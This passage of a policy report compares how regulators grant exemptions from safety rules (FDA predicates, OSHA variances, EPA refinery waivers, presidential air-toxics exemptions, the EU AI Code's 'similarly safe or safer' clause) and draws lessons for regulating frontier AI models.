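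A first permit lasts 24 months unless the permit specifies a different term, and a renewal lasts 48. To renew, the holder must report its experience, including roughly how many shipments it made and how many leaked, if it knows. If it made none, it has to explain why it still needs the permit. PHMSA can modify, suspend or end a permit if it would no longer grant the same application, if the application was inaccurate, or if the holder knowingly broke the terms in a way that shows it is unfit. The holder normally gets 30 days to respond, but PHMSA can act immediately to avoid a risk of significant harm.

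PHMSA publishes a list of every permit it grants, denies or modifies. It can also answer an application by starting work on a general rule if many other companies are likely to want the same thing.

### Workplaces

Section 6(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets an employer apply to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a permanent variance from a workplace standard. The employer must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that its workplace will be as safe and healthful as if it followed the standard. If it does, OSHA must grant the variance, whereas NHTSA and PHMSA may refuse even an applicant that meets the test.

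The employer must give a copy of the application to its workers' representative and post a summary for workers. OSHA also publishes the application. Workers can demand a hearing and take part in it, and OSHA can inspect the workplace before deciding. The order specifies what the employer must do instead of following the standard. It has no fixed end date, but after six months the employer, its workers or OSHA can seek to change or revoke it through the same procedure. A separate temporary variance covers employers that only need more time to comply.

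Crews digging tunnels under water sometimes work in compressed air, which keeps water and mud out. If they return to normal pressure too quickly, they can get decompression sickness (the bends). OSHA's standard includes tables, adopted in 1971, for how slowly to lower the pressure. In 2014, OSHA granted a variance to Tully/OHL USA, a joint venture digging a water tunnel under New York Harbor, to use newer French tables in which workers breathe oxygen for part of the decompression.

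OSHA could compare the two methods by the share of workers who fell ill. By then, specialists knew that the official tables protected workers poorly at high pressure, so matching their safety was not very demanding. A regulator that uses an outdated standard as its baseline may approve an alternative that is better than the rule but still worse than good practice elsewhere.

Coglianese and colleagues found that most exemptions give the people who lose protection little chance to object, and the hearing addresses this problem. It works for a tunnel because the people at risk are known and can describe what actually happens at the site. It would be harder to copy for a frontier model, since a pandemic or an attack on a power grid could harm almost anyone. The developer's safety staff might be the nearest equivalent to the tunnel crew, at least in knowing what happens at the company.

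### Which parts depend on a measurable baseline

| Procedure | Who starts it | What the applicant must show | Public notice | Duration | Renewal and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: equivalent-safety finding | Manufacturer seeking design approval | Other features make up for the unmet rule, and nothing makes the aircraft unsafe | Memorandum afterwards | Life of the design approval | No renewal; FAA can order changes to an unsafe design |
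| Aircraft: exemption | Person or company bound by the rule | Public benefit, and either equal safety or no adverse effect on safety | Summary and comments, with exceptions | Set in the grant | New petition before expiry |
| Aircraft: special conditions | FAA | Compliance with a standard written for that design | Usually a draft for comment | Life of the design approval | No renewal; FAA can order changes to an unsafe design |
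| Cars: commercial exemption | Manufacturer | One of four grounds, plus public interest | Notice, comments and published reasons | Two or three years of production | Full new application; ends if no longer in the public interest or obtained with false information |
| Hazardous cargo: special permit | Shipper, carrier or packaging maker | Equal safety, or adequate protection if the rule sets no level; fitness | Notice and comments for most new applications | Normally 24 months | Normally 48 months, with an accident record; immediate suspension to avoid serious harm |
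| Workplaces: permanent variance | Employer | Equal safety and health, more likely than not | Notice to workers and public; hearing | No fixed limit | Workers, employer or OSHA can seek revocation after six months |

A legislature could copy much of this into an AI statute even without a way to measure how safe a model is. It could require public notice, written reasons, a fitness check on the developer and an expiry date, and it could let the regulator suspend an exemption immediately. It could also adapt the 2,500-vehicle cap, for instance by limiting how many customers may use an exempted model, although such a limit would have little effect once the developer had published the weights.

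The equality test itself is harder to copy for AI. NHTSA can compare a car's stopping distance of 73 metres with a limit of 70. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it sets no passing score on tests of dangerous abilities and no maximum probability of catastrophe. So a developer that offered to replace part of its framework with, say, stricter control over customers couldn't report how far it fell short of the law or how much of the shortfall the replacement made up. Trading one protection against another, as the overall-safety ground for cars allows, is even harder because both would have to be expressed in terms of harm.

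Renewing an exemption based on experience has the same problem. A shipper with two leaks in 40,000 deliveries has useful evidence about its packaging, but two years without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that an AI model is safe, because nobody would have expected a catastrophe in that time under the ordinary rule either. Letting other companies join an exemption also depends on a fixed design that one applicant has already tested, but two AI models trained by the same method can have different abilities, and a small amount of further training can change either of them.

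Regulators have two ways to proceed when they have no existing baseline. The FAA writes a standard for the particular design, and PHMSA requires a hazard-by-hazard analysis where its rule sets no level of safety. Similarly, an AI regulator could write biological tests for the biology developer's model, if it employed people who knew how, or it could require the developer to list each route from the model to a weapon and explain what would block it.

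The developer could probably describe most of those routes, such as a customer with a false identity, a toxin that the screening software doesn't recognize, or theft of the weights. PHMSA would also expect a probability for each. A cylinder maker can estimate a probability by bursting a few hundred cylinders, but the biology developer would have little evidence except expert opinion.

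## Can a new product be judged safe by comparison with an older one?

Where a safety duty sets no measurable baseline, a regulator can compare a new product with an older one that people already use. American law lets most medical devices onto the market this way, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a more limited version for frontier models. The comparison takes little time or money, but a regulator learns little from it if nobody ever checked whether the older product was safe.

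### Predicates and substantial equivalence

Before 1976, American manufacturers could generally sell a medical device without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. That year, Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. According to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review that the FDA commissioned, Congress originally expected the agency to approve every device in the riskiest class, Class III, before sale. For approval, a manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

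Most devices take a shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the federal food and drug statute. The manufacturer picks a predicate, an already authorised device, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA's decision goes roughly like this:

- It checks that the two devices have the same intended use. If they don't, the application fails.
- It compares the technology. If that is the same too, the new device usually passes.
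- If the technology differs, it asks whether the difference raises a different kind of question about safety or effectiveness. If so, the application fails.
- Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Since 1990, the FDA has been able to demand clinical studies for this.

Suppose a company puts a new motor in an insulin pump. It can run the old and new pumps side by side and measure how accurately each delivers a set dose. If the new pump also has software that chooses the dose based on the patient's blood sugar, the FDA has to ask whether the software chooses well. Comparison with the old pump can't help answer that, because the old pump has no software for choosing doses.

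A device with no suitable predicate used to fall into Class III automatically, however harmless it was. In 1997, Congress created the De Novo route for such devices when their risk is low or moderate. The FDA weighs the device's own benefits and risks and decides which controls would make it reasonably safe. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type subject to those controls, and later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through this route after a study of 900 patients. The software detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. A competitor that names IDx-DR as its predicate is therefore comparing its product with one that was tested on patients.

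The FDA can also exempt a whole type of device from the 510(k) route once it has enough experience with that type. It considers whether the type has a history of harm or false claims, whether people understand what makes the device work safely, and whether a user would notice a fault before anyone was hurt. In 2017, the FDA exempted more than a thousand Class II (moderate-risk) types. A product loses the exemption if its maker gives it a new intended use or a fundamentally different technology.

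These are class carve-outs based on a record of use, and their quality depends on that record. In January 2021, the US health department proposed to exempt more than eighty further types of device, including several kinds of software for reading medical images, mainly because the FDA had received few reports of harm. The next administration withdrew the proposal in April. Those reports are an incomplete record, because doctors and patients don't report every injury, and a patient may never find out that the software missed a tumour.

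### What the record shows

The Institute of Medicine found that Congress meant 510(k) as a temporary measure while the FDA classified the devices already on sale, but the route became the main way for devices to reach the market. The Institute's committee concluded that the route is not, with some exceptions, intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't be made to do so while the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. Most chains of predicates lead back to devices sold before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed. The committee recommended that Congress replace the route once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better.

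The committee also said it didn't believe there was a public-health crisis. It found the data too poor to say how safe the cleared devices were, but thought that decades of clinical use gave at least some confidence in the oldest ones. That is a fair point in favour of comparison, but it applies only when the predicate has been in use for a long time.

The check on new technology seems to have led to few formal refusals. According to figures that the Institute of Medicine cites, about 15% of the Class II and III applications that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the agency found about 99.5% of those equivalent. The figures leave out applications that manufacturers withdrew because they expected a refusal, so the check may have stopped more devices than the figures show.

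The best-known failure is the DePuy ASR, an artificial hip whose ball and socket were both metal. DePuy Orthopaedics (2005) named two lines of metal-on-metal hips and a range of ball heads with adapter sleeves as the predicates for an early version. The FDA cleared a later version, the ASR XL, in July 2008, also without a clinical trial. In some patients, the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hips in August 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

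*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh and colleagues, 2013) traces one implant's predicates, the older devices it was compared with, back through their own predicates and finds 95 different devices. A manufacturer could claim equivalence to parts of several older devices, so an implant could combine parts that no older device had combined. Metal-on-metal hips belonged to Class III, the highest-risk class, but the FDA had not yet required full approval for them. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that even a recalled device can serve as a predicate, as long as its maker recalled it voluntarily and neither the FDA nor a court formally took it off the market.

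*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) looked for a pattern across 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves that label for defects likely to cause serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 104 devices that had gone on to serve as predicates themselves, 50 (48.1%) had a descendant with such a recall.

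These percentages alone don't show that a recalled predicate makes a device riskier, because every device in the sample had been recalled. The researchers therefore added a comparison with matched predicates that had no Class I recall. Devices that relied on recalled predicates were about 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Part of this difference could come from the kind of product, since a ventilator fault is more likely to kill someone than a thermometer fault, and matching may not remove every such difference. But even the low end of the interval, 3.6 times, is a large effect.

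*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers a much broader sample. Of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, 11% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. MedTech Dive reports that recalls were 81.2% more likely than average when the application cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices whose applications cited older predicates had fewer recalls, which fits the Institute's view that long use is some evidence of safety.

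Direct evaluation doesn't prevent recalls either. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. A regulator therefore has to keep monitoring a product after release, whichever route it took to market. The recall rate doesn't show that full approval works worse than comparison, because the devices that need full approval are more dangerous to begin with.

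### The FDA's reply

When the Institute's report came out in 2011, Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said that the agency didn't want to abolish the 510(k) route but was open to improving it. In 2014, the FDA issued guidance that stopped manufacturers from taking the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In 2016, it finally required full approval for metal-on-metal hips.

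In 2018, the agency said that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and proposed to steer manufacturers towards newer ones. The finding by Everhart and colleagues suggests that this could backfire, because a newer predicate's faults have had less time to emerge. Draft guidance from 2023 seems to use better criteria. It recommends predicates with no unresolved safety problems and no recalls caused by their design. But these are only recommendations, and the statute still doesn't bar recalled predicates.

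### How small differences add up

A chain of comparisons can go wrong even if every reviewer is careful. Suppose 3% of patients with the original hip implant need another operation within five years, and reviewers of each new implant either can't detect or will accept a rate up to a tenth higher than that of the older implant it is compared with.

- The second hip has a rate of 3.3%. Reviewers compare it with the first and accept it.
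- The third has a rate of 3.63%. They compare it with the second and accept it.
- The eleventh has a rate of about 7.8%. They compare it with the tenth and accept it.

After *n* steps the failure rate is 3% × 1.1^*n*, so after ten defensible decisions the eleventh hip fails more than two and a half times as often as the first, and no reviewer has compared the two.

This is the worst case, because every change makes the hip worse. Manufacturers usually try to improve their products, and good and bad changes may partly cancel out. But a test that rejects only clear deterioration lets slight deterioration through, and pressure to cut costs can push many changes in the same direction. Drift can also happen without any change in a measured rate. One hip has a new alloy, the next a shallower cup, and the next a larger ball. Each change may be harmless on the hip where it first appeared but harmful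 when combined with the other two.

The simplest protection is to compare every successor with the same fixed standard. With a ceiling of 3.3%, the third hip fails. In 2019, the FDA opened an optional route of this kind for some well-understood device types. Instead of testing its device against a predicate, a manufacturer can show that the device meets performance criteria the agency has published. A fixed standard needs revision as products improve, and whoever sets it must first know which measurements matter.

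### Ship fires

International fire rules for ships have used a fixed baseline for alternative designs since 2002. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees the SOLAS treaty, which contains detailed fire rules. For example, fire-resistant walls must divide a passenger ship into zones no more than 48 metres long, with no more than 1,600 square metres on any deck. Regulation 17 of chapter II-2 lets a shipowner depart from such rules if an engineering analysis shows that the alternative design is at least as safe as one that follows them.

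Suppose a cruise line wants an open atrium 60 metres long. Under the IMO's guidelines, its design team lists the rules that the atrium breaks and works out the purpose of each. It then identifies how a fire could start and spread there, and picks the scenarios to analyse. Next it chooses measurable criteria, such as how many minutes passengers have before smoke hides the exits. Finally, it calculates the results for a conventional layout that follows the rules and for the atrium with any extra sprinklers and smoke fans the team proposes. If passengers have eleven minutes in the conventional layout and nine in the atrium, the team has to add protection or give up the design.

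The government whose flag the ship flies decides whether to approve the analysis and sends the details to the IMO for other governments to see. The ship carries the documents. If the owner later changes an assumption or an operating limit, for instance by filling the atrium with shops, the team has to repeat the analysis.

The designer of a 70-metre atrium has to compare it with a layout that follows the 48-metre rule, even if twenty ships already have approved 60-metre atriums. The procedure has other weaknesses, since a mistake in the fire model can recur in every analysis and an owner can choose which country's flag to fly. It also works only because engineers can calculate fairly well how heat and smoke move through a room, and AI developers have no comparable calculation for their safeguards.

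### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk and contains an exemption that resembles the 510(k) route. A company that has signed the Code can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model and skip some duties. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

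The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must be unable to reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from measurement error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, for instance in their safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new one materially riskier. The company must also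 leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know.

| Duty | Ordinary model with systemic risk | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Company's own tests and qualified outside evaluators | Company's own tests |
| Testing after release | Free access for outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No such access |
| Updates to the AI Office | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | No six-monthly update, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
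| Public summary of the risk report | Where necessary to assess or reduce risk | None |

The company still has to identify risks, keep its safeguards working, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the criteria. It doesn't need the Office's approval first, so the exemption is self-determined. Outsiders may never learn that a company has used it, because the exemption also removes the public summary.

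*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a company that trains three sizes of model at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The company could assess the largest in full, apply similar safeguards to the smaller ones, and do much less work on those. This seems a sensible use of the clause because the models come out together, the company knows all of them well, and the smaller models are probably weaker than the largest.

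A separate clause exempts a model from all of the Code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model. But the clause doesn't require the downloadable model to be safe, so one dangerous public release could exempt every weaker model from these duties.

### Protection against drift

The exemption for models already on sale in July 2025 repeats the mistake that Congress made with devices sold before 1976. A model could become a reference even if no one had completed the Code's assessment of it. The damage is smaller here, because a new model qualifies only if it is about as capable as the reference or less capable, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025. The company also can't ignore evidence that the reference is dangerous.

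The Code doesn't expressly say whether comparisons can form a chain, in which model A is assessed in full, model B qualifies by comparison with A, and model C qualifies by comparison with B. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes what a model like B skips as "exempted" or "reduced" parts of that assessment. This suggests that C must use A as its reference. A company could reply that B completed everything the Code required of it. Under that reading, several "minor increases" in a row could add up, as they did for the imaginary hips. The AI Office could rule this out with a sentence of guidance.

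The Code does better than the 510(k) route when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. If A loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete all the duties it skipped for B. American law has no comparable step for a device whose predicate is recalled. But six months is a long time for AI, and B can stay on sale without outside testing during that time unless the company concludes that B's risks are no longer acceptable.

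### Similar scores, different risks

Two models with the same scores can still differ in how dangerous they are. Benchmarks are less useful for telling models apart when scores are near the maximum. If both models answer 98% of the questions on a virology test, the test can't show that one of them can also plan laboratory work for a week without help. The condition about new ways for the harm to happen should cover this difference, but only if the company thinks of that possibility. Likewise, whether a difference is "known" depends on how hard the company has looked for it.

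Cost can matter as much as skill. Suppose the reference model finds a way into a protected computer in 10% of attempts, at €10 each, and a smaller model succeeds in only 3%, at €0.50 each. An attacker with €10 gets one attempt from the reference model and twenty from the smaller one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

The smaller model scores lower but is more useful to this attacker, because a break-in either works or doesn't and he can keep trying. The calculation wouldn't apply to making a pathogen, where each failed attempt takes weeks and uses up materials.

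Circulating copies of the Code differ on these points. The text by Samwald and colleagues lists "affordances" among the differences companies should consider, a term that elsewhere in the Code includes how cheaply and widely people can run a model. The web version, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves affordances out of that list but requires benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk, while the other text calls only for "relevant" ones. Under the strictest reading, which combines the two, a company comparing a cheap model with an expensive one would have to explain the difference in cost.

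A company whose model has an important new ability should fail the condition about new ways for harm to happen, and would then have to assess the model in full, much as the maker of a device with no predicate has to use the De Novo route. But the company itself decides whether the ability is new, and the exemption lets it leave out the outside evaluators who might disagree.

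## What happens when exemptions rest on hardship or discretion instead of safety?

The American route for medical devices at least compares a new product's safety with an older one's. Hardship waivers, and exemptions that an official grants in the national interest, may not require any showing about safety. Oil refineries, power plants and chemical factories have received hundreds of such exemptions since 2025. Several of the failures had causes other than the use of individual exemptions, so these cases don't by themselves show that individual exemptions don't work.

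### Small refineries and renewable fuel

The federal Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners to put a set amount of renewable fuel, such as ethanol, on the market each year. Refiners meet their share with tradable credits, which they can buy or earn by blending renewable fuel into their own fuel. This is energy policy, and excusing a refinery doesn't directly endanger anyone, but regulators have applied the same hardship test for fifteen years, so there is a long record of how it works.

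Congress first exempted every small refinery until 2011. A refinery is small if it processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, whoever owns it, and many belong to large multinational companies. Since 2011, a small refinery has been able to petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to extend its exemption because of "disproportionate economic hardship". As EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) notes, the statute doesn't define that phrase. It only requires EPA to consult the Department of Energy and to consider that department's study of small refineries along with "other economic factors".

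The department did the study twice and got opposite answers. In 2009 it assumed that every refinery would pay the same for credits, and found that none would suffer disproportionate hardship. Congress told it to redo the study with input from small refineries. In 2011 it assumed that refineries unable to blend fuel themselves might pay more for credits, and found hardship at 14 refineries. The 2011 study also introduced a scoring system that EPA still uses. One part measures how much harder compliance is for a refinery than for others, for instance because its local customers don't want renewable fuel. The other measures whether the cost threatens the refinery's survival. At first, a refinery had to score above a threshold on both to qualify.

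EPA then changed its approach several times:

- In 2015, Congress directed the energy department to recommend half an exemption for a refinery that passed either threshold. EPA went further and started giving those refineries a full exemption.
- In 2022, EPA denied all 105 petitions it decided. It reasoned that refiners recover the price of credits from their customers, so the duty caused no refinery disproportionate hardship. It denied 26 more in 2023, largely for the same reason.
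- Since August 2025, the score has generally determined whether a refinery gets a full exemption, half of one or nothing.

The table shows how much outcomes varied under the same statutory test. The November 2025 figures come from *EPA Grants RFS Small-Refinery Exemptions* (Neeley, 2025), and those for 3 August 2026 come from *EPA allows new exemptions from biofuel mandate* (Heller, 2026).

| Decided | Petitions | Full exemption | Half exemption | Denied | Ineligible |
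|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 | Included in denials |
| July 2023 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 | Included in denials |
| 22 August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| 7 November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

Since August 2025, EPA has granted at least half an exemption on 186 of 231 petitions, or 81%. The first batch of 175 petitions covered nine years of obligations, going back to 2016, and EPA had already denied many of them.

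### What the courts required

Courts have given EPA wide latitude in granting exemptions. In *Hermes* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the agency has broad discretion over which economic factors to consider. In *HollyFrontier* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a refinery can get an "extension" even if its earlier exemption has lapsed. EPA had previously denied 54 petitions for past years, relying on a lower court's opposite ruling. Zimmerman reports in *RFA Pleased Gap Year Petitions Being Denied* that the agency at the time thought it inappropriate to excuse a refinery from an old duty it had already met.

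The same Washington court ended the blanket denials in *Sinclair* (2024). It found that EPA had looked at the cost of compliance instead of economic hardship and had failed to consider other economic factors. It also found no adequate evidence that every petitioner recovered its costs from customers. A refinery that is struggling mostly for other reasons can still qualify if the renewable-fuel duty makes its hardship worse. The Supreme Court took up a related case in 2025 but decided only which appeals court should hear it.

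EPA now grants exemptions using an energy department test that it concedes probably overestimates what credits really cost a refinery. The test, which measures whether a refinery can survive, assumes that it recovers none of the price of its credits. EPA still thinks that refiners generally recover that price, but says it lacks the local price data to make a better estimate. Suppose credits add ten cents to the cost of a gallon. Every refiner that needs them charges about ten cents more, and an exempt refinery can sell at that same price and keep the ten cents. EPA decided the 2025 petitions eight months after the year had ended, so the exemption was a windfall for any refinery whose customers had already paid for the credits.

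### Who pays, and who can check

On 31 August 2026, EPA excused 29 refineries from 1.76 billion credits. According to EPA (2026), it had expected to excuse 990 million when it set the national quotas. It plans to propose adding the whole difference to what refiners owe for 2026 and 2027, which would leave other refiners with most of the extra burden. Energy Connects' *Trump EPA Waives Refiners From Biofuel-Blending Mandate* noted after the 2025 decisions that those companies might also sue.

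That kind of correction isn't available for most safety duties. Refiners can make up a missing gallon of ethanol because one gallon is as good as another. If a state excused a struggling AI developer from testing its model for dangerous abilities, its competitors couldn't make up for that by testing their own models twice. The people exposed to the untested model would bear the risk. The hardship exemption for small car makers has the same weakness.

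Outsiders, including competing refineries, can't check whether EPA applied its test correctly. EPA published its legal reasoning, a general explanation of its scoring, and the totals, but not the appendices with each refinery's scores and the reasons for each decision. The refineries claim that the appendices contain confidential business information, and EPA hasn't yet ruled on that claim.

The decisions also move the price of credits, so anyone who knows them in advance can profit. EPA complained in August 2026 that misleading reports had caused significant volatility, and said it was working with the federal commodity markets regulator to address possible manipulation. The energy department is now reconsidering how it uses the 2011 method.

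### Exemptions from air-toxics rules by email

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the President exempt an industrial plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years. The technology needed to meet the limits must be unavailable, and the exemption must be in the national security interests of the United States. No president had used the power before 2025.

That March, EPA invited companies to apply by email before the end of the month. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* (2025) lists nine rules that the agency was reconsidering, covering industries from coal power to tyre manufacturing. Applicants had to name the plant, the standard and the period they wanted, and explain why they met both conditions. Applicants didn't have to estimate how much more pollution their neighbours would breathe or offer them any other protection.

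ProPublica obtained at least 3,000 pages of the resulting emails. In one, the owner of a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin wrote that keeping its compliance costs low was important for national security. The plant received its exemption 11 days later. By May 2026, the President had exempted more than 180 plants in 38 states and Puerto Rico, and about 250,000 people lived within a mile of them. EPA had taken formal enforcement action against more than 70 of these plants in the previous five years.

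Coal power plants were the largest exempted group, with 71. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* counts 40 plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Another 50 were chemical plants and refineries, according to E&E News' *Greens challenge EPA air pollution passes*. Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026) reports that more petrochemical plants received exemptions in July 2026.

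The statutory test is quite strict as written, since a company that can buy the necessary equipment doesn't qualify for an exemption. The dispute is over whether anyone applied the test. The White House told ProPublica that the rules required technologies that exist only in the imagination of EPA officials, but several utilities had publicly said they were already installing the controls. The campaign group NRDC, one of the plaintiffs, argues that EPA's own evidence shows the technology in use at a majority of the exempted coal plants. That evidence wouldn't show that every plant could comply, because equipment that fits one site may be hard to install at another before the deadline. Somebody would have had to check the individual plants, and EPA says it only forwarded the emails and "played no role" in the determinations.

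The President appears to have granted some exemptions without close review. One proclamation listed a Louisiana plant as being in Alabama and exempted an Alabama plant that may not exist. According to a complaint published by Earthjustice, the President exempted all eleven of the country's coke plants, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, without analyzing any of them individually. If so, the exemption was individual only in form. A class carve-out for coke plants would have had the same effect, but EPA would have had to propose it, take comments and explain why the pollution was acceptable.

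The plaintiffs also argue that the exemptions were a way to suspend rules while EPA reconsidered them, which they say Congress prohibited. The coal plants' exemptions fit that description best, because in February 2026 the administration repealed the stricter limits the plants had been excused from, making their temporary relief effectively permanent.

Community and environmental groups have sued five times. The government argues that the groups have no standing to sue, that the statute gives the decision to the President, and that courts can't review his findings of fact. In September 2025, a judge paused the coal plant case for six months, partly because new rules might make it pointless, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemptions are lawful. If the plaintiffs do win, most of the two-year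 exemption period could already have passed.

### The energy department's exceptions office

Peter Schuck of Yale Law School studied a much better-run system in *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984), an article that began as a report for the federal advisory body ACUS. From 1973 to 1981, the US government controlled the price and distribution of oil. Firms that suffered badly under the rules could apply to the energy department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which could excuse a company from a rule or order one company to sell oil to another. The standards were "special hardship", "inequity" and "unfair distribution of burdens", which left nearly everything to the office's judgment.

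ACUS found that the office handled a large caseload, decided important cases quickly and produced work generally regarded as high quality. The office could grant relief at once when a delay would have amounted to a refusal. Case-by-case decisions also suited an industry with many kinds of company, because officials couldn't foresee how a general rule would affect each one.

The Cato Institute's *Dispensing Justice at DOE* summarizes the four episodes the study covers. In the first, the office relieved small refiners of payments under a national subsidy scheme. It treated similar companies differently, and sometimes the same company differently from one year to the next. Schuck thought the relief also reduced the pressure on Congress to settle policy on small refiners properly.

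The second concerned two fairly large refiners, Union Oil and Ashland Oil, which lost supplies in the Iranian embargo of 1979. Competitors objected that the two had made a bad bet by expanding without securing enough crude oil. Hardship relief has this problem in general, because a regulator that looks only at how badly a company is doing may reward the one that prepared least. In AI, that could be a developer that never budgeted for safety testing.

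In the third case, an exception led to a better rule. Price controls on Alaskan oil gave one distributor, Sohio, such an advantage that its gasoline sales in the other mainland states rose by 25%. The office couldn't abolish the subsidy that created this advantage, so it ordered Sohio to pay $14 million into a special account, mainly to force the department to act. Two months later, the department addressed the problem with a general rule.

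The last was the gasoline shortage of 1979. The government still allocated fuel to petrol stations according to what they had bought in the same month of 1972, and relied on the exceptions office to adjust for everything that had changed since. The office had 926 pending cases in January and nearly 10,000 by September. No office could have judged that many cases carefully, but most of them existed only because the rule was seven years out of date. A frontier AI law with a fixed compute threshold could cause a similar surge in applications if it let developers apply individually for exemptions and nobody updated the threshold as computation got cheaper.

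ACUS also noted that the office often granted interim relief after a brief hearing. Companies made plans that relied on this relief, so withdrawing it later was hard and possibly unfair. The same could happen if hospitals or software companies built products on an AI model while its exemption was still provisional.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The US government has also made individual decisions about frontier models, but these weren't exemptions, because federal law didn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers could voluntarily submit a model to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing.

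On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). Anthropic's statement that day referred to a directive to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the order as a restriction on "Mythos-class" models. It also says the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The government later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic.

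This order was the reverse of an exemption, since it restricted Anthropic but not its competitors, and lifting it put Anthropic back in the same position as them. It is better described as case-by-case clearance, in which officials decide one model at a time whether customers may use it.

The reported reason was safety. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and told administration officials. A government may well be right to cut off access quickly in that situation and investigate afterwards. Sexton objects that the officials hadn't taken part in earlier safety evaluations of the model, and that nobody had systematically determined that it was more dangerous than its rivals. He writes that when the administration lifted the restrictions, it didn't explain the decision or describe any changes that had made the model safe.

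He also asks whether OpenAI would have received the same treatment, given Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. His evidence is fairly weak. He says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but he cites an article comparing how well the two models write code, which is little guide to how easily someone could get round their safeguards. His criticism of the silence afterwards is stronger. Officials have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but they could have said whether Anthropic had fixed it and what test the model had to pass. Other developers would then know what to do if they received such an order.

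### Which failures come from judging cases one at a time

The hardship test would still be weak if the legislature had given the same relief to a whole class. Congress exempted every small refinery until 2011, and the first study it ordered found that none of them would have suffered disproportionate hardship. A class carve-out based on cost can be as poorly justified as an individual exemption based on cost, and it covers more companies.

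Individual exemptions don't have to come without reasons either. The car safety regulator publishes its reasons for each exemption, while the President's proclamations gave the two statutory grounds in general terms. Secrecy is harder to avoid, because a single refinery has to prove hardship with figures that its competitors would like to have, whereas a legislature can exempt all refineries below a certain size without seeing anyone's accounts. A frontier developer applying on safety grounds would have a similar problem, because an attacker might learn from its test results where the model is weak. In both cases, the agency could publish a summary of its reasoning and withhold the details.

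Other failures do come from deciding case by case, and a strict safety test wouldn't prevent them:

- Applications can arrive faster than officials can study them, as in 1979.
- Two similar applicants can get different answers, especially if different officials decide or some time passes between the cases.
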